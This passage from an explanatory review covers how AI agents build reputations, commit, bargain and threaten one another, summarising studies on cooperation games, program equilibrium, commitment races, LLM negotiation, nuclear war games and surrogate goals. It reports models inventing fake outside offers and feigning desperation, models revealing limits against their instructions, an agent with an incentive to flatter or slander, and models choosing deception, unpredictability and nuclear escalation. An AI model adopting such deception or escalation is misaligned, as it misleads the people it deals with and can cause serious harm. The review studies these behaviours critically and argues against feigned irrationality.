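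The form of the information also differed. Zhu and colleagues' agents read verdicts in plain language, while those in CoopEval read lists of past moves and had to interpret them. The test with one-digit messages suggests that this difference matters, since cooperation fell when agents had less help interpreting what a donor had done.

The games also differed. Zhu and colleagues used the donation game, where helping is a simple choice that affects one other agent. CoopEval included a three-player game, where withholding help from a defector also hurts an innocent partner, and a game that requires several steps of reasoning. The models it tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma, which is the most similar to the donation game.

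The two studies are compatible. Reputation can work well among similar agents that share a way of judging each other, and poorly in a mixed group that has only raw records. An open market for AI agents would probably resemble the mixed group more. But the newest models in either study date from late 2025, and later models may use records better.

### How models judge other people's behavior

An LLM can also affect reputations without playing, if people or agents ask it who behaved well. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios in which a donor helps or refuses to help someone with a good or bad reputation. The models had to label the donor good or bad.

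Almost all the models agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad. Most also approved of helping a bad person but differed on whether refusing was acceptable, which puts these models somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models were mostly closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one close to stern judging.

Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 people who judged each other by these norms, with b/c = 5 and a 1% error rate. When everyone shared the same opinions, people cooperated about 96% of the time under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most of the models' norms would therefore have produced between 50% and 75% cooperation.

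Llama 3.3 70B's norm did best when opinions were shared, but almost nobody cooperated under it when opinions were private, as one would expect of stern judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation but held up much better when opinions were private. The best choice of judge would therefore depend on whether a platform publishes one verdict for everyone or people each consult their own assistant.

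Small inconsistencies in a norm can also reduce cooperation. GPT-4o's norm looked like simple standing but produced little cooperation, because it sometimes approved of refusing to help a good person. The verdicts of nearly all the models also varied with the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names, and even more with the situation described.

The researchers tried to improve some models' verdicts by changing their instructions. When they told models to maximize cooperation, every model they tested moved towards image scoring. That would help if opinions were private, but with shared opinions it would lead to less cooperation than simple standing.

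Wei and colleagues found that newer models also preferred simple rules when they asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge members of three-person groups. Both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back, whatever the other members' reputations. After the researchers explained the principles of the leading eight, or said the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riding, the models became more willing to excuse people who held back.

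But they did so mainly when both of the other members were bad and only occasionally when one was. This is backwards for a mostly good population, where a rare defector is almost always grouped with good members and so would hardly ever be punished.

### Agents that learn from reward

LLMs may cooperate partly because they were trained on text about cooperation. Agents that start with no such knowledge and learn only from rewards provide a clearer test of whether reputation itself gives them a reason to help.

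In *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), 15 learning agents repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma in random groups of five. Each agent formed opinions of the others and, in most versions, averaged its opinions with those of other agents. The agents learned to cooperate about 95% of the time with reputation and to defect without it.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its reward in every round. Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating in this game, but moving from the worst reputation to the best adds 2 per round. An agent could therefore have a reason to cooperate even if other agents never treated it better for doing so.

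Their second game was Harvest, in which ten agents collect apples that grow back only if some are left. Agents can also temporarily knock each other out of the game. Reputation more than doubled the average harvest. Sharing opinions with the whole population produced the largest harvest but also the most inequality, possibly because agents with bad reputations became targets everywhere and couldn't recover. Sharing opinions only with neighbors kept most of the gains without the extra inequality. The researchers' program made all of these agents report their opinions truthfully.

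In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) rewarded their agent only with what it earned in the donation game. This makes learning much harder, because the reward for helping arrives late and from someone other than the agent that was helped. When Ann helps Ben, what he says about her changes her reputation, and that changes how Cara treats her. An agent that sees only its own rewards can't easily tell which of its past actions earned them.

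In this method, the agent estimates each link in the chain from what it can observe and multiplies the estimates together. Suppose one more unit of help from Ann raises the recipient's rating of her by 0.9, a rating counts for half of her reputation, and each point of reputation makes the next donor 0.8 units more generous. That unit then brings her 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 units of extra help the next time she is a recipient. With b = 3, the extra help is worth 1.08, slightly more than the cost of 1.

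Lin and colleagues tested this on an agent with two fixed opponents. One never helped, and the other helped more when both its own reputation and its partner's were good. The agent earned 99% of the payoff it would have had with full cooperation. Agents trained with standard learning methods ended up rarely helping anyone. When each pair could meet only once, so only indirect reciprocity was possible, the new method still reached 79%.

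The agent also learned what to say about others, and its reward gave it no incentive to be honest. It did well by giving the cooperative opponent a better reputation, because that made the opponent more generous. This flattery happened to support cooperation, but a learner that could gain by slandering a rival would have just as much incentive to do so.

One learner among fixed opponents is still far from a society of learners. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* covers that case mathematically for image scoring. It assumes that agents already refuse recipients they know to be bad and are only learning whether to help the rest. They keep helping if

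γq > c/b,

where q is the chance of seeing a partner's reputation. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.5, the discount factor must exceed two thirds. Patience and information can therefore partly replace each other, but a shortage of both rules out cooperation.

Programmers can also build agents to reason about other players. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) describes one such agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It uses direct reciprocity when games repeat and indirect reciprocity when others can observe one-off games. In simulated evolution, it outcompeted existing fixed strategies.

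### New names for old cheats

A person who cheats a partner can't easily take on a new identity, but an AI agent's owner may be able to register the agent again under a new name in seconds. In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that when names are easy to change, communities have to treat newcomers with some distrust, which makes honest newcomers worse off.

The donation game shows how much distrust is necessary. Suppose that donors always help recipients with a good record and help newcomers with probability t. An agent refuses to help, saves c, and immediately changes its name. It can expect to need help once before its next turn as donor, so the new name costs it b(1 − t) on average. Cheating doesn't pay if

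t < 1 − c/b.

When help gives the recipient b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the donor, donors must help newcomers less than two thirds of the time to deter cheats from returning under new names. Forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat has the same limit, because a new name erases a past defection just as forgiveness does. Honest newcomers lose at least 1 on average before they have built a record. A fee of more than 1 to register a name would deter cheats equally well, and donors could then help every newcomer.

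The models in CoopEval lacked this caution. They cooperated more with partners who had no history than with partners who had just cooperated, so an agent might have gained by dropping even a good record. But agents lacked a history only in the first round, when nobody had one. To find out how LLM agents treat real newcomers, researchers would have to introduce some into an established group.

### Copies of the same model

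An owner can also run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and if all of them can post reviews, their fake reviews can far outnumber a few honest ones. An agent with ten good reviews and ten bad ones has a 50% approval rate, but 80 fake good reviews would raise it to 90%. Zhu and colleagues' agents withstood two colluding liars by relying on their own experience. That defense would be much weaker against hundreds of liars in a market where an agent has never met most of the others.

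If a thousand agents run the same model with the same instructions, one agent's behavior is evidence about how the others will behave, so a reputation could attach to the model as well as to each agent. But an update can suddenly change the behavior of a model that already has a reputation. Pires and colleagues found that models from the same family, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged people by very different norms.

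Observers that run the same model may also agree with each other more than people do, which would bring their judgments closer to public assessment, under which more norms can sustain cooperation. But they would also tend to make the same mistakes, so they would be unlikely to correct an unfair verdict. Agreement isn't guaranteed, since some models changed their verdicts when only the names or the setting changed.

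### Complete records and false ones

In models of image scoring, cooperation fails when donors too rarely know a recipient's past. Software could almost eliminate this problem by logging every transaction. But Vallinder and Hughes limited what their agents saw, partly because the language models they tried couldn't use a full history, and in CoopEval, cooperation was lower when records were longer. A market might do better to keep the complete log and have ordinary software summarize it briefly for the agents.

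A log is also useful only if it is accurate. In both of those experiments, the researchers' software supplied the records, so no agent could forge one. Outside the laboratory, a digital signature can prove which account posted a review, but not that the reviewer was honest or that the transaction took place.

ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, sets up three public registries for AI agents. One gives each agent an identity, one collects feedback from its clients, and one records independent checks of its work. According to the proposal, people can create fake accounts to inflate an agent's reputation. The standard leaves others to build rating systems on top of the feedback registry and to decide which reviewers to trust.

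Its identities are tokens that owners can transfer, so a cheat who doesn't want to start again as a newcomer could buy an agent with a good record. The buyer would get the record but not necessarily the model or instructions that produced it.

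## Threats, bluffs and binding commitments among AI agents

On *Golden Balls*, Nick could bluff because Ibrahim couldn't read his mind, and he could then split because nothing forced him to keep his word. With a computer program, other agents may be able to read its code, and the program may be bound to do what it said it would.

Code can make an agent's commitments binding. A person who vows never to take less than 60% may give in after hours of haggling, but a program whose code rejects every lower offer will keep rejecting them. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes an agent in which fixed code calculates every price and the language model only writes the messages, so pleading with it shouldn't change the price. But an owner who can edit the code overnight is hardly committed, just as Schelling's house buyer would hardly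 be committed if he could cancel his bet cheaply. Written instructions to a language model are even less binding than editable code, because models sometimes ignore them.

Another program may also be able to read an agent's code before deciding what to do. This makes a real commitment easy to believe, and bluffing fails because the code would show, for example, that the agent gives in after an hour. Reading the code works best for short programs. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and no one can tell from reading them what offer it would accept.

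Finally, thousands of agents can adopt the same posture on the same day. Suppose agents meet in pairs to divide 1, and some stubbornly insist on 0.6. The others accept 0.4 from a stubborn agent and split evenly with each other, while two stubborn agents get nothing. Stubborn agents do better than the others only while they make up less than a fifth of the population. People might gradually abandon a posture that stopped working, but one software update could make every agent stubborn at once, and then no pair would reach a deal. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, warn that a company that swaps the model behind its agents could unknowingly change every negotiation they conduct.

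### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves, and each program can read the other before acting. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

Ann and Ben play a single donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Ann submits a program that helps if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise refuses. If Ben submits the same program, both programs help and each owner earns 2. If he submits a program that refuses, Ann's program refuses too, and he gets 0. Two strangers can therefore cooperate in a game they play only once, where tit-for-tat would be no use.

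Two programs that always refuse also form an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), which uses the same payoffs, therefore examines which equilibria exist and which of them an evolving population would reach.

The matching rule is also brittle, because one extra space in Ben's program makes both programs refuse. In 2014 researchers published a sturdier design called FairBot, which helps if it can prove that the other program will help it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld replaced the proof with a simulation. With a small probability, say 5%, his program helps unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation contains another until,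 after 20 steps on average, one helps unconditionally. Each earlier step copies that result, so both programs help. A program that always refuses gets help only 5% of the time, which is worth 0.15 to its owner instead of 2.

Reading code has been harder in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a 2013 tournament gave each program its opponent's source code, but analyzing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents. Language models may be better at analyzing code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that they could write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

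### The race to commit first

Readable, binding code helps bullies as well as cooperators. If Ben's program reads Ann's and finds that it will reject anything below 0.6, his best reply is to accept 0.4. Each owner therefore wants to commit while the other can still adapt.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described where this could lead in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). An agent that chooses purely by expected consequences threatens anyone who seems likely to give in, and gives in to credible threats regardless of their history, so Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. In a game of chicken, two of them would race to throw out the steering wheel. What each agent knows matters more than which one commits first in time, because an agent that has learned of the other's commitment has to adapt to it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it knows much about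 the other or has thought hard about which commitment would be wise.

In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AIs, Ann's and Ben's, each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying by different standards of fairness. Suppose they have 100 hours of computing time to divide, and Ann's AI can use at most 50 while Ben's can use all 100. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains, gives each 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, so Ann's AI gets about 33 hours and Ben's about 67. If Ann's AI has committed to fight unless it gets at least 50 hours, and Ben's unless it gets at least 67, they will fight, although each is asking only for what it considers fair.

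Kokotajlo argues that even a clever agent that sees this coming may commit before it is wise enough to choose well, because although it benefits from waiting and learning more, it also wants to influence others who are learning about it. He also answers the objection that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. People can't bind themselves for life on a whim, he says, whereas an AI could do so by altering its code, and some AIs may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

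The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that superintelligent agents could escape commitment races by not simulating each other until they had committed. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the method might keep a small overlap between two agents' demands from escalating into disaster. Agents could also agree on a delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that both could withdraw if their demands clashed, but then they might race to exploit the delay.

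An agent has to prove its commitment to the other side, so for now the race to commit first is probably limited to agents whose owners can show simple, fixed code.

### How language models haggle

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that feigning could raise an AI agent's payoff. On a test platform called NegotiationArena, GPT-4 negotiated against a copy of itself that had extra instructions. When the copy was instructed to fake desperation and beg, its payoff rose by as much as 20%. In games where the players had up to eight turns to divide $100, a copy instructed to be cunning and insult its opponent got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. But some of the talks collapsed, so its average payoff stayed at about $49, the same as without those instructions.

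In bargaining theory, desperation is a weakness, because the side that loses more by waiting gets less. Feigning it may have worked on GPT-4 by arousing something like sympathy, or because training had made the model too agreeable, which Albayaydh and Zhao suggest is why models concede early. Newer models may not be fooled by it, but they can still try it. In a game from *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), a seller planned in its private reasoning to open at twice its cost and "act desperate".

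Models also bluff without being told to. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in negotiations over the sale of a house. The seller could accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer could pay up to $235,000. Each model played both sides of 100 negotiations. GPT-4.1 nano invented an outside offer 5% of the time and o4-mini 7%, compared with 3% for people.

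Inventing an offer is easier than feigning stubbornness. A buyer who falsely claims she can get a similar house for $227,000 doesn't have to seem obstinate, since even a reasonable person wouldn't pay more. The difference between 7% and 3% is small, and the researchers used another language model to label the tactics, so this is weak evidence that models lie more than people.

The models' concessions followed rigid patterns that depended little on their bargaining strength. People's offers centered on the middle of the range, and they typically settled at $230,000. As buyers, all four models centered their offers on $225,000. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini typically sold at that price too, which left the seller with no gain. When Shah and colleagues gave one side better alternatives and more time, most models failed to take advantage. As a buyer, o4-mini conceded fastest when it was in the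 stronger position. Abreu and Gul's obstinate types also ignore circumstances, but they hold out for a good share.

Larger models have weaknesses too. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated the NegotiationArena games with six models available in late 2025. Each model had its own bargaining style, which suggests that better reasoning does not lead to a single best way of bargaining. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller and a weak buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. When Gemini proposed how to divide 100 units with GPT-4.1 mini, it kept an average of 83.

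When each model played against itself, the first offer correlated strongly with the final price (0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini). This suggests that an ambitious opening offer may help an agent more than feigning irrationality, though it doesn't prove that a higher offer would have raised the price. Opening offers also clustered on round numbers such as 50, whatever the item had cost the seller, so an opponent could learn to predict them.

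Formal rules can make such talks more reliable. Agents from many companies can now exchange messages through Google's Agent2Agent protocol. It specifies how messages travel but doesn't ensure that the resulting deal is efficient or honest. Albayaydh and Zhao added bargaining rules and a checker that rejects messages breaking them. They tested two small Llama models on a task where each agent valued a different good more. In free conversation, the agents reached agreement about 97% of the time with one model and 93% with the other. With the rules, they always agreed, and the checker made the results less variable. The agents still captured only 76% to 84% of the possible gains, while splitting everything in half would have captured 75%.

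Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. The bidder who valued the item most won all 30 auctions with each model, but it bid its true value of 90 every time with Llama 4 Scout and only once with Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model's bids ranged from 75 to 100, which looks more like imprecision than bluffing. A model may therefore not bid its exact value even when honesty is the best strategy. A checker can catch a bid that breaks the rules, but it can't verify whether an outside offer exists.

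### Simulated nuclear crises

The clearest example of a model feigning irrationality comes from a war game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, every model wrote a private assessment of the situation, publicly announced a move and secretly chose its actual move, which could differ from the announced one.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
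|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in which it treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| Announcements that matched the move | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
| Opponents' ratings that called its announcements not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Wins against the other two models | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Gemini wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait", which resembles Nixon's "madman" strategy. It was also the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war. Its use of unpredictability made opponents distrust it, and it won the fewest games.

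Twelve games per model are too few to show that unpredictability caused the losses. Payne's instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini may have been partly playing an assigned role. The 0% for GPT-5.2 seems too low, because in at least one case the model wrote that an accidental escalation had given it an opportunity to use a "madman" strategy.

Threats rarely made the models back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which ranged from alerts to actual attacks. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when it was losing. Feigning madness works only against an opponent who will give way.

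A reputation for restraint was more useful for deception. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear attack, which a random accident in the simulation escalated to all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. A rational player who imitates tit-for-tat also cooperates until near the end and then defects. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 intended to deceive or just changed its behavior as the deadline approached.

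### Giving threats a harmless target

A threat does the most damage when the target refuses and the threatener carries it out. A surrogate goal redirects the threat toward something harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* with an example like the one below.

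1. Alice wants Bob to leave a local market. She can threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business.
2. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as it would about the advertisements.
3. Alice learns of this and believes it. Threatening to burn the money now works just as well for her and costs the same.
4. The agent gives in or refuses exactly as often as it would have before.
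5. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

Suppose that the advertisements would do Bob $500 of damage, that leaving the market would cost him $100 and earn Alice $100, and that his agent gives in 60% of the time. If Alice always carries out a threat that fails, she gains an average of $20 from either kind of threat. Bob loses an average of $260 when she threatens him with advertisements, but $60 when she threatens to burn money.

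Few people would care whether a rival burned her own money, so the agent's preference looks irrational, but the plan requires it to be real. Bob might be tempted to have his agent secretly ignore threats to burn money. If Alice suspected this, she would go back to threatening Bob with advertisements.

Surrogate goals are an example of safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that benefit everyone, whatever their original strategies. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, argues that such changes can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. This would help agents in a commitment race, since even a clash between binding commitments would do less damage.

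### Testing surrogate goals

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a threat to burn money as they would treat an ordinary one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, a threat to burn money and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. They compared four methods:

- **Prompting** explains the surrogate goal to the model and tells it to adopt it.
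- **Fine-tuning** trains the model on examples of the desired responses.
- **The three-step method** has the model detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation.
- **The three-step method with a trained translator** also trains the model to do the rewriting.

The fresh conversation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less willing to give in.

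The researchers measured the difference between the chance of giving in to a threat to burn money and the chance of giving in to the matching ordinary threat. Fine-tuning produced the smallest difference, the three-step methods a slightly larger one, and prompting a much larger one.

They also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn without any threat, such as in a bush fire. An agent with a surrogate goal should behave normally in these scenarios.

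| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behavior when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Poor | Just over 5% if the model reasoned in writing, over 10% if it didn't |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three-step methods | Nearly as good | At most 1% to 5%, depending on the model |

Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, while the other methods had little or no effect on test scores. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favor the three-step approach. With GPT-3.5, however, that approach produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model refused to rewrite many of the threats.

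The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others of that generation, so current ones may need less help. Some also responded to threats in ways that the researchers had to correct before the test could work. For example, some never gave in to any threat, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The experiment tested only Bob's half of the arrangement, without an Alice, so it can't show whether a real threatener would switch to burning money.

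### Objections to surrogate goals

She might not switch if she knows something that Bob doesn't. Suppose the advertisements would also bring Alice $20 worth of new customers. Running them would then cost her only $80, so she would prefer that threat. To make threatening to burn money equally attractive, Bob's agent would have to give in to such threats 64% of the time instead of 60%. But that would make threats more profitable for everyone else and invite more of them. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this difficulty, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists it as one of two key obstacles.

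Even when costs are equal, Alice has no reason to switch. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to advertisements, but if she didn't notice, the agent would refuse more of the threats that can actually hurt him.

Surrogate goals also don't stop extortion. Baumann acknowledged in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that the agent may still hand over resources, which could make a malicious threatener more powerful. The aim is only to prevent the worst outcome, in which someone carries out the original threat.

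Real disputes are also more complicated than the test scenarios. Bob might respond to hostile advertisements by running his own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. DiGiovanni adds that AIs, or the people overseeing them, might make binding commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements before anyone proposes one. His *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) outlines how to test models for such tendencies.

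### Should an agent feign irrationality for its user?

Bianchi and colleagues found that pretending to be desperate or acting aggressively could substantially improve a model's chances of beating another. The case for such tactics is that an agent works for its user and should get a good deal. An agent that bargains poorly can cost its user a lot, as GPT-4.1 mini did against Gemini 2.5 Pro in experiments by Ríos and colleagues.

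But the evidence that feigning pays is thin. The 20% gain came from one tactic used against one old model. Cunning and insults raised the average payoff in the other games, but not when players divided $100. Shah and colleagues call invented outside offers "deceptive tactics" and consider them one of their more troubling findings. Such lies also hurt honest users. Suppose one buyer in five really has another offer. If 3% of the rest invent one, 89% of such claims are true, and sellers have good reason to believe them. If every agent invents an offer whenever its user lacks one, only 20% are true, and buyers with real offers lose most of their advantage.

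The danger of escalation depends on what happens when a bluff fails. In a house sale both sides lose a deal, but in Payne's simulations the result could be nuclear war. Threats in those simulations provoked escalation more often than compliance. An agent that feigns irrationality may also face another agent doing the same, and neither can safely assume that the other will back down.

On this evidence, an agent shouldn't feign irrationality on a user's behalf. It can be firm without pretending, for example by keeping its user's limit secret. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, several models often revealed their limit when selling a house, even though their instructions forbade it. GPT-4.1 mini typically sold for the lowest price it could accept and gained nothing, while people in the same position gained about $5,000. A user can also put a real limit into code that the other side can check,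 or propose an enforceable contract like those that worked best in CoopEval. The safest limit is the point at which the user would rather walk away, because she then loses nothing by rejecting a worse offer.
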